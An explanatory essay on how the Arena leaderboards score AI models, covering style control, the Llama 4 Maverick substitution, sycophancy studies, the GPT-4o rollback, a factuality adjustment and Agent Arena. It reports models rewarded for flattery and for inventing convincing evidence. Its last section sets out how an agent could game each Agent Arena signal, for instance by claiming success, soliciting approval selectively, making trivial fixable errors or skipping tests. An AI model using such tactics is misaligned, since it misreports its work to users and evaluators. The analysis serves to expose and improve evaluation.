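For some months, style control was an optional extra for readers. A screenshot from 17 April 2025 in Willison's *25 posts tagged "chatbot-arena"*, a page from his weblog, shows the models ranked by unadjusted score, with their style-controlled rank in a second column. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for 2nd by unadjusted score and were both 4th with style control.

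Arena probably made style control the default on its leaderboards between April and August 2025. On 26 August, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made scores without style control the default for search-assisted models because style affected those votes differently. That exception makes sense only if style control was already the default on other boards. Scores quoted in launch announcements from before and after the switch may therefore not be comparable. Arena's public ranking history includes scores with and without style control for text, user-uploaded images, search and documents.

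Voters' tastes changed little during the switch. LMArena (2025) found that the style weights were fairly stable in votes from April to July of that year. This is unsurprising, since the adjustment changes how the operator counts votes and gives nobody a reason to vote differently.

### Tone and emoji

In the spring of 2025, the operator noticed that new models sounded more excited than older ones. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published that April, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five tones, with instructions to judge only the manner of the reply and not its subject:

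| Tone of the answer | Weight in the regression | Win rate against a neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 54% |

A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of almost 100 Arena points, but the win rates reflect every difference between the answers, not just tone. If the newest and strongest models are also the most cheerful and talkative, cheerful answers will often win for reasons unrelated to tone. The regression weights for tone, which control for the model, length and formatting, correspond to a much smaller effect. The weight for length was 0.238, eight times the weight for a very positive tone.

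Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that the very negative answers were often replies to requests such as "roast me", where a polite refusal to be rude would be the worse answer. Users sometimes ask for a particular tone, so a control that removes the effect of tone also removes some credit for following instructions.

Emoji had almost no effect of their own, with a weight of −0.004 that stayed slightly negative when LMArena left out length and formatting. Voters may have liked the enthusiasm that often comes with emoji rather than the emoji themselves. OpenAI had listed "fewer emojis" among the improvements in a March 2025 update to GPT-4o, and Willison noted that the updated model went straight to second place.

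With tone and emoji added to the existing controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena has since used the same technique to control for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles, and it found two new patterns in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The company added a term for each pattern to the regression in May. LMArena had found something similar to the second pattern in 2025, when Gemini models did better in later rounds if the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model.

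### What style control can't separate

Style control adjusts for only four features, so others can still affect the score. It does not count tables, jokes, confident phrasing or praise for the user's question, and a developer can tune a model to produce all of them. LMSYS pointed out that the regression could include more features, such as phrases typical of refusals or qualities that an AI model picks out. But the operator would have to think of each new feature and find a way to measure it, and flattery is much harder to count than headings.

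The regression also cannot distinguish useful length from padding. Suppose a model answers mathematics questions with a worked solution while its rivals give only the result. Its answers are longer, and they win partly because readers can follow the reasoning. LMSYS cites this kind of explanation as something that may make an answer both better and longer. These wins increase the weight the regression gives to length. That weight applies to every model, so a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents' loses 43 points whether the extra words explain a proof or repeat the question.

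Whether length helps or hurts an answer also depends on the request. Someone who asks for the capital of Mongolia wants one word, while someone who asks for a lesson plan wants several pages. A single weight for length averages over both kinds of request, and Arena's decision to treat search separately shows that this average can be wrong for a whole category of use.

A randomised trial would give better evidence. The operator could take one answer, write a padded version and a version with extra explanation, and show each voter one of the three at random. If padding won as many additional votes as explanation, voters' preference for longer answers would be mostly a bias. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials on length and formatting, because its existing analysis relied on whatever answers models happened to write.

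Developers can also optimize for the adjusted score. The formula is public, and it compensates a model for short answers by the number of points that brevity loses on average. Suppose a developer shortens its model's answers by one standard deviation relative to its rivals' answers. The adjustment adds 43 points. If the shorter answers lower the unadjusted score by only 20 points, the adjusted score rises by 23.

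That gain may be deserved, because a model that says the same in half the words has improved, even though its ordinary score would have fallen. But the developer could also keep the votes by replacing bullet points with tables or by adding compliments, neither of which the formula counts. Style control reduces the benefit of padding and makes unmeasured ways of pleasing voters relatively more attractive.

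On balance, the adjusted ranking is the better guide for most readers, since length is the largest known influence of this kind and the easiest to exploit. If a model holds its place in both rankings, as ChatGPT-4o did in 2024, length and formatting contribute little to its rank. If a model drops ten places after adjustment, a reader would need to look at some of its answers to judge whether their length is a fault.

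### Two models named Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 family in early April 2025, with two models available for download. Meta's announcement reported an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. That score put Maverick in second place, unusually high for an open-weight model, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The score belonged to a different model, listed on the leaderboard as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta described as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that many people assumed it was the public release, then noticed that the Maverick they could use lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one in the battles.

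LMArena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the prompts, both answers and the votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often contained emoticons. LMSYS had begun adjusting for these features eight months earlier, but style control was not yet the default, so the headline rank still included their full effect.

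The operator also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked behind several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, AI News reported. By the end of April it was 35th, a ranking that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised in an interview with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On Scale AI's leaderboard that September, the downloadable version tied for 12th among 13 entries, though by then it was competing with newer models.

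In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected developers to. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it promised to update its rules.

Meta replied that it experimented with many kinds of variants, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it looked forward to seeing what developers would do with the open model. The company did not explain why its release announcement had cited the score of a different model from the one it released.

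Meta had a partial defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the platform's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name correctly included the word "experimental". But heise found no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model. Careful readers could have learned that an experimental version had earned the score, but not how differently the downloadable model behaved.

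The case combines two of the ways to get a higher score, tuning to voters' tastes and substitution. Meta tuned an experimental version to voters' tastes, which produced the high rank, but released a different model. If Meta had released the experimental version, the score would have been accurate for the model people used, and the only dispute would have been whether voters' tastes were a good guide to quality. Meta had also tested 27 private variants before the launch, so luck may have added a few points, but not enough to explain a fall of more than 30 places.

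### What Meta's leaders said afterwards

Zuckerberg was more open than Meta had been. In the same interview, quoted by Willison, he said it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" of Maverick that could be near the top of the leaderboard. He said the released model ranked lower because it lacked that tuning. He called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and said Meta would judge its models mainly by how people used its products. As an example of the leaderboard's failings, he named Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered a great model although it was not near the top.

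Zuckerberg's account fits the public record, though he had an interest in playing down a leaderboard on which his released model did badly. It also counts against the operator's claim, made at about the same time in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that any sizeable gain in score has to come from a substantial improvement in the model. If Zuckerberg is right, a team can gain dozens of places with little effort by training its model to please voters. The experimental version may well have been more pleasant to chat with, but it is much less likely to have been better by the same margin at programming or reading contracts, the kind of work many people download open models to do.

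Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company, gave a second account. In a *Financial Times* interview reported in January 2026, he said that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He also said that Zuckerberg had been very upset and had lost confidence in everyone involved.

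His description amounts to substitution on a larger scale. A table of results under one model name suggests that a single model does well on all the tests. If one version earned the chat score and another the coding score, there may be no single model that does well at both, in which case buyers can't get what the table seems to offer.

In the quoted remarks, LeCun talks about benchmarks in general, without singling out Arena or naming the tests affected. He was also on bad terms with parts of the company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes an interview full of criticism of Meta's AI organisation. LeCun's account adds little to what Meta had already disclosed about Arena. It is some evidence that results on other benchmarks were affected, but it comes from one senior insider and doesn't establish how many were affected or by how much.

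### Rules against substitution

Under the rules in force since April 2026, Meta could not list its experimental entry in the same way. Arena now requires written confirmation that an entry shown before release is identical to the model the developer will release, and the developer must publicly commit to a two-week deadline for public access. If the two models differ or the developer misses the deadline, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the public version.

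Arena also removes a listed model from the leaderboard if its developer doesn't keep it available for at least 30 days, so a company can no longer earn a high score with an expensive version and withdraw it the following week.

The preliminary label, which Arena introduced in September 2025 for models first tested under a code name, also helps against substitution. If the public version is weaker than the one tested earlier, new votes should lower its score.

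These rules would probably have prevented the Llama 4 episode, because Meta could not honestly have signed the confirmation. A false confirmation would have been easy to expose, since anyone could download Maverick and compare its answers with the published battles. Proprietary models are harder to check because only the developer can see the weights, so outsiders have to infer from the answers whether two services run the same model.

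A developer can also alter a model's answers without changing its weights. Arena lets developers choose a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt could ask for long, warm and well-organised answers. The weights on Arena and in the developer's own service would be identical, and the written confirmation arguably true, but customers who use the model without those instructions would get plainer answers. Arena could fix this by publishing the system prompt beside each score.

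A leaderboard score can also become outdated if the model changes after the test. Some developers keep updating a model under the same name. Willison warned in March 2025 that building software on "chatgpt-4o-latest" was risky because the model could change without notice. Arena lists dated versions of such models, so its score can remain accurate for a version that customers no longer receive. Arena can correct for changes it knows about. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards. In August it replaced the scores of two image models that it had been reaching through another company's servers with scores from the developer's own service.

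A signature also cannot reveal whether a developer treats Arena as a special customer. Arena's requests arrive through an account the developer can recognise, so the developer could give them more computing power or send them to a better version of the model. There is no public evidence that any company does this. To check, Arena could open ordinary customer accounts under other names, send the same prompts through both routes and compare the answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed that simple statistics on wording are usually enough to tell models apart, so a swap as large as Meta's would show up quickly. A small difference in quality would take many more prompts to find, because the same model gives different answers to the same question.

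## Flattery and errors that voters do not catch

Even with style control, a model can win votes by telling people what they want to hear, or by making mistakes they don't notice.

Suppose a man writes that he skipped his sister's wedding to watch a football final, and asks whether that was wrong. A friendly answer might sympathise with him and still tell him to apologise. An answer that assures him he did the right thing is sycophantic, whatever its tone, because it agrees with him at the expense of his interests. If he then asks for a train to his sister's town and the model confidently names one that doesn't exist, that is a persuasive error. The model isn't agreeing with any opinion of his, but he may well vote for the answer that sounds surer.

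Agreement is not sycophantic when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures "inappropriate agreement", which means validating something the user says when the situation calls for a correction or at least a caveat. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing models around users' well-being, similarly distinguishes supporting people from endorsing their beliefs. It cites reports of users who were unsure what they were experiencing and whose chatbots kept affirming a delusional explanation instead of suggesting ordinary ones.

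### How approval can turn into flattery

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer trains a reward model on people's choices and then adjusts the chat model to score well with it, the method Arena used on FLUX.2-dev. If people favour agreement even slightly, the reward model will reflect that preference, and each training step can make the chat model a little more agreeable. A developer that tests several private variants and releases the top scorer also selects for flattery, even without training on votes, because a more flattering variant is more likely to win.

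*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this preference, analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of being chosen. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

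The researchers then showed crowd workers pairs of replies to 266 misconceptions. One reply in each pair endorsed the misconception persuasively, and the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Arena voters may find a correction harder to accept, because they are judging replies to their own messages rather than to somebody else's mistake.

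Whether flattery grows during training depends on what else the training rewards. As Anthropic trained Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise arguments that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

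Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with AI judges. Some judges rewarded a value such as supportiveness, while others rewarded its opposite. The copies trained for the value agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts, and the gap grew steadily from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 points after 1,000 (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had chosen 20 values likely to have this effect, and values they picked at random moved the rate in both directions.

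*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated different models' replies to 60 standard messages and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

### What Arena's voters reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence about the leaderboard. They examined 12,759 Chatbot Arena battles in which the user had made at least one claim. An AI judge placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and assessed whether the user's claims deserved agreement:

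| How the two answers compared | Winning answer | Losing answer | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% |
| Only one to agree inappropriately | 10.9% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Only one to challenge a user who was right | 2.2% | 6.3% | 91.5% |

When exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, it won 55% of the time. When exactly one answer wrongly challenged the user, it lost 74% of the time. Voters thus penalized wrongful challenges much more than they rewarded inappropriate agreement, so a developer that makes its model less argumentative may deserve the votes it gains if the model wrongly challenges users less often.

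Flattery earns only a small reward on average. In roughly 20% of battles, one answer agrees inappropriately and the other does not. A model that always gave the agreeing answer in those battles, and won half of all the others, would win 51% overall, a lead of about 7 Arena points.

But voters reward agreement much more on some requests. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, as the man who skipped the wedding might, the more agreeable answer won more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose among four answers, the difference was −2.3 points, so the preference may depend on who votes and how researchers ask the question. On Arena, when users were wrong but had signalled that they were open to disagreement, the winning answer was slightly less agreeable on average.

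These raw counts do not adjust for length or for differences between the models. The judgements are also uncertain. Given the same answers, three AI judges flagged between 31% and 42% as inappropriate agreement, although all three rated winners as more agreeable overall. The researchers did the work at Meta, which develops its own chat models and so has some interest in finding that preference data are mostly harmless.

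An earlier study, *ELEPHANT* (2025), found a similarly mixed pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice, 359 of them from a collection of LMSYS conversations. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ in how they handled the user's framing of the problem.

### How people rate flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how such advice affects people. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

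The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

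Participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the experiments that measured it, they were about 13% more willing to use the source again. One experiment also varied the tone, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how good they thought the reply was. A developer can therefore keep a warm tone while removing the undeserved agreement.

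These ratings differ somewhat from Arena votes because each participant saw only one kind of reply. A voter who sees flattery beside an honest answer might notice the flattery, or might choose it because the honest answer seems harsh by comparison. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval without including neutral replies, which readers tended to take as mild approval.

Ratings from real use support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Claude users. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average for conversations that appeared to have actually distorted a user's values or actions, but above average for those that appeared to have distorted a user's beliefs about reality. One possible reason is that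 people can regret an action, but don't know that a belief they still hold is false.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

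OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, it wrote that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check.

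Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' favourable reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

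OpenAI collected this feedback on a product, not through a leaderboard. Neither account mentions Arena or shows how the withdrawn version would have scored there. But OpenAI's user tests can include side-by-side comparisons, which require the same kind of judgement as an Arena battle. The episode shows that a sample of users can approve of a model that its developer withdraws within days for sycophancy. Arena's voters could make the same mistake, particularly after a single exchange.

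A leaderboard may also understate how sycophantic a product is, because an anonymous battle normally starts without any information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of users had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

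### Training that makes mistakes harder to see

Votes can also reward a model for hiding its errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an early open model from Meta, using a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For each question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, Llama-2-7B had to choose one of two answers and argue for it.

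The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge whether the model's choice was correct. These evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question, and they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers repeated the experiment with a reward model that had learned from human ratings of similar arguments. They also tried a programming task, in which a different model earned its reward by passing two simple tests and students had ten minutes to judge each program:

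| Source of the reward | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes (reading) | 40.8% before training, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Ratings of similar arguments (reading) | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Two simple tests (programming) | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

After the model was trained on Arena votes, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong choices. In the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' handful of tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, so the problem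 came from the reward, not the training method.

The experiments tested small models that are now old, on only two kinds of task. The evaluators were not Arena voters and, unlike Arena voters, had a financial reason to be careful. The study shows that optimising for Arena votes can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

### Citations and confident mistakes

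Search-assisted models link to sources in their answers, but few people have time to open the links. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on such answers and found that voters favoured those with more citations. For about 800 conversations, an AI system also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Voters favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with weights of 0.273 and 0.285 in the Bradley–Terry regression. For a typical difference between two answers, these weights correspond to about 47 and 50 Arena points.

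The researchers stress that these are correlations. A model that finds more pages may write better answers for other reasons, even if some of its links are irrelevant. Still, the similar weights suggest that voters rarely check whether a citation supports the claim.

Other groups of voters seem to be more careful. On *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, people clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that human judges of research answers penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, and preferred fewer citations overall. But in the literature reviews that *OmniScientist* (2025) examined, people voted almost entirely by the number of citations. So voters do not always check sources, even when the questions are about science.

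Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in discrediting free voting, makes a much broader accusation, that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and reward confidence over truth. Besides the cake-pan answer, it published a battle about *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer wrongly said that Dorothy speaks a certain line when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed the line at her arrival in Oz. These two examples show that false answers can win, but not that they usually do. Surge AI gives no timing data to support the two-second figure.

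Surge AI's finding that 52% of 500 votes were wrong is also hard to reconcile with other checks. If every vote and review had named a winner, random voting would have produced about 50% disagreement, so Arena's voters would have done no better than chance. But when three experts rejudged 100 Search Arena votes, they agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. Surge AI may have counted ties as disagreements or picked unusually doubtful votes.

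### Arena's factuality adjustment

On 14 July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking, for its text and search boards. Arena calculates it in four steps:

1. It draws battles at random and uses software to split each answer into single claims.
2. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. A president's age qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job does not.
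3. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena then corrects these estimates using a set of claims whose accuracy it has already verified.
4. It averages the probabilities for each answer and compares the two averages.

The comparison works like a vote that can be partly won. If the averages are p_A and p_B, answer A's result is:

y = 1 / (1 + e^−((p_A − p_B)/T))

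T is a constant that Arena sets so that these results vary as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, an answer averaging 0.95 would score 0.82 against one averaging 0.80, which would score 0.18.

Arena then looks for the model scores that best fit both kinds of result. Apart from a small technical term, it minimises:

(1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts

Each L measures how badly the scores fit one kind of result, and w is the weight on factuality. Arena sets w at 25%. It argues that this is enough to keep inaccurate models from the top, and that a model that avoids mistakes by being useless will still lose too many votes to reach it.

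By the launch, Arena had labelled over 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. On the text board, answers averaged 5 checkable claims, of which 87% were true, or about two false claims for every three answers. On the search board, answers averaged nearly 10 claims, of which 89% were true.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply. Overall, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between popularity with voters and factual accuracy. Voters therefore do not seem to reward falsehood in general, but a high vote score is a poor indicator of how often a model is wrong.

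The adjustment was optional at launch. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a help page updated on 15 July, tells readers to open the filters and select "Factuality" under "Corrections". Readers cannot change the 25% weight. The page also warns that the checks are "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people.

Developers could exploit the averaging by adding obvious truths to answers. An answer with four true claims and one false one averages about 0.8 if the checks are nearly certain. Adding five obvious truths raises the average to about 0.9 without removing the false claim. Developers could also train their models to make vaguer statements that Arena does not count as checkable.

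### Praise that contains no false claim

Arena's factuality adjustment can catch sycophancy when a model repeats a checkable falsehood, such as a user's mistaken claim that two cake pans are the same size. But it would miss most of the flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied, because statements like "you did what was right for you" are opinions.

Suppose a woman asks whether she should put her savings into a restaurant. One answer calls the plan inspired and praises her courage. The other warns her that the location is poor and tells her how many restaurants in her city closed last year. Under Arena's rules, the flattering answer contains nothing to check, and the result depends entirely on the honest one:

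| Honest answer | Result of the factual comparison |
|---|---|
| Makes no checkable claim | Arena leaves the battle out of the factual part |
| Makes claims that are true overall | Tie |
| Makes claims that are false overall | The flattering answer wins |

In such a battle, the flattering answer cannot lose the factual comparison, because Arena does not penalise answers for making no claims. That decision is sensible, since many good answers need none. The human vote still counts, but voters already rewarded the flattery. This gap matters because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found one of the strongest preferences for agreement on invalid claims about morals and relationships, where there is often no fact to look up.

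The tone adjustment that Arena tried in 2025 would not fix this either, because it measures whether an answer is enthusiastic but not whether the user deserves it.

A better test would change who is asking and keep the facts the same. Sharma and colleagues did this by asking assistants to comment on a text, sometimes saying that the user had written it and sometimes that the user had not. The assistants were more positive when told that the user was the author. Arena could run a similar check on moral questions by having the brother tell the story of the missed wedding in one conversation and the sister in another. If a model assures each of them that the other is entirely to blame, it is flattering at least one of them.

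## Scores drawn from working sessions instead of votes

In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web search or a programming environment. Agents are hard to compare in battles. A baker who wants a website may exchange dozens of messages with an agent while it writes files, runs them and fixes what breaks, and few people would go through that twice to cast a vote. Arena therefore gives each visitor a single agent and scores it on what happens while they work together.

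These sessions are much closer to real work than most battles are. In one week around the launch, visitors held 128,244 sessions containing 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by looking things up (10.8%) and planning (10.6%). The agents averaged about 16 tool uses per session, and people downloaded the resulting files more than 50,000 times. By 13 August, the overall ranking drew on 1,793,983 sessions and covered 49 models, according to Arena (2026).

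### Five signals, then four

Arena started with five measurements, which it calls signals, and revised them on 18 November:

| Signal in June 2026 | What Arena measured | After the November update |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was to approve or disapprove | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether messages such as "looks great" outnumbered ones such as "this is broken" | Same |
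| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | Only the very next response counts, and it also succeeds if the user builds on it or redirects the agent |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after causing an error, with a penalty for giving up | Renamed Bash Reliability, with two definitions |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | No longer in the score |

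Bash is a program that runs typed commands. Arena defines Bash Reliability in two different ways on its current help page. The first definition is avoiding errors that the agent itself causes, such as a mistyped option, and the second is needing few retries after such an error. An agent that often makes these errors but corrects them at once would do badly on the first definition and well on the second.

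### From sessions to a score

Arena calls its method causal tracing. It works like a drug trial that compares many drugs without a placebo:

1. Arena picks a model at random for each new session. As sessions accumulate, beginners and experts, and easy and hard tasks, spread evenly across the models.
2. For each signal, it averages the outcomes of each model's sessions. It corrects for drawing some models more often than others, and gives recent sessions more weight.
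3. It subtracts the average of all the models, usually counting each model equally.
4. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference.
5. It averages the differences across the signals with equal weights.

For a single signal and K models, the effect of model m is:

effect of m = Y_m − (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_K)/K

Here Y_m is the model's average outcome. If users approve 70% of one model's tasks, 60% of another's and 50% of a third's, the average across the three is 60%, and their effects, measured from that average, are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model with 80% approval joins, the average rises to 65% and the first model's effect drops to +5, even though that model has not changed.

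The new model lowers every older model's effect by the same 5 points, so their order stays the same. Fleisig and colleagues showed that copied models can reorder a Bradley–Terry ranking, but they could not do so here. Random assignment also prevents a developer's supporters from choosing its model. To favour it, they would have to recognise it during a session, and the site does not reveal the name even afterwards.

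Arena keeps the same model throughout a session unless a response is likely to fail and leave the session broken, in which case the system may switch to another model. If Arena credits the original model with the final outcome of these sessions, an unreliable model benefits from its replacement's work. If Arena discards the sessions, the scores leave out some of the original model's worst failures.

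In August, Arena still reported the combined effect as a percentage called "net improvement", and Claude Opus 5 led with +12.19%. By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks 69 models and settings on programming sessions, had switched to numbers that look like Arena scores. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,380. The formula for battles can't reliably convert that 107-point gap into a win rate, because the two models never faced each other in a battle.

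On Task Completion alone, Fable 5.2 scored 1,338, just 4 points more than Opus 5.5 and 8 fewer than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, so nearly all of its overall lead over Opus must come from praise, steerability and Bash Reliability. Fable was also slower and far more expensive to run, with a median of $33.11 and about an hour per task, against $8.60 and 26 minutes for Opus. Arena publishes cost and time beside the scores but does not count them as signals, so a developer can gain points by having its model do more computing on each task. The extra computing may well improve the work, but customers might not choose to pay for it.

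### How a developer could raise each signal

Nobody has publicly shown that a developer gamed Agent Arena. The possibilities below come from analyzing how its signals are defined. Training a model to score well on such signals could lead to most of them, even if the developer didn't plan it.

**Task Completion.** An agent can claim that everything works and summarize the job as a neat list of ticked items. The baker can see whether her website looks right, but she may approve it without testing whether orders reach her inbox. An agent can also influence who clicks. Suppose two agents each satisfy 60 of their 100 users, and a fifth of users normally click to approve or disapprove. Each agent would get 12 approvals and 8 disapprovals, or 60% approval. If one of them learns to ask for a click only when the user seems pleased, and twice as many satisfied users respond, it gets 24 approvals and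 8 disapprovals, or 75%. Random assignment can't prevent this, because it balances who starts a session, not who clicks. Arena could reduce the problem by asking a random sample of users for a verdict at a moment the agent doesn't control.

The praise vs complaint signal counts messages, so small compliments can outweigh a serious complaint. An agent could show the baker a colour scheme, a logo and a photo gallery in turn, and ask each time what she thinks. Three replies of "lovely" would outnumber one complaint that the order form is broken. Flattery may help too, since people rate sycophantic replies more highly.

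**Steerability.** The easiest way for an agent to raise its correction success rate is to make mistakes that are easy to fix. If it makes two mistakes that are hard to fix and corrects one, its rate is 50%. If it also makes eight trivial ones, such as using the wrong font, and corrects them all, its rate rises to 90%. Agents can also gain by giving in to users who are wrong. If the baker insists on a mistaken tax rate and the agent adopts it, she accepts the change and the correction counts as a success. If the agent keeps the right rate, she may reject its work.

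If Arena's Bash Reliability score counts retries, an agent can follow every error with a command that cannot fail, such as printing "done", and appear to recover immediately. If the score uses the share of commands that fail, the agent can add harmless ones. Five errors in 50 commands is a 10% failure rate, and adding 50 commands that only list files would cut that to 5%. An agent could also avoid recorded errors by not testing its own programs. Arena counts a bug in a script the agent wrote as the agent's error, so running the script can reveal a failure that would otherwise stay hidden until the user found it.

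An agent that rarely uses tools has few chances to name one that does not exist. Before November, it could have protected its tool hallucination score by answering a question about this week's train times from memory instead of searching, even though the user would have received a worse answer.

An agent that attempted less would do better on several signals at once. If a user asked for an online shop, it could build attractive product pages and suggest leaving payments for later. It would then make fewer errors, receive fewer complaints and have less to correct.

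Combining several signals makes the scores somewhat harder to game, because an agent that prints "done" after every error will still annoy a user whose website doesn't load. Someone who needs the result also has more reason to look closely than a visitor who skims two anonymous answers, so crude tricks are less likely to work than in battles. The scores are weakest for work whose faults appear only after the session ends, when the user has already given feedback.

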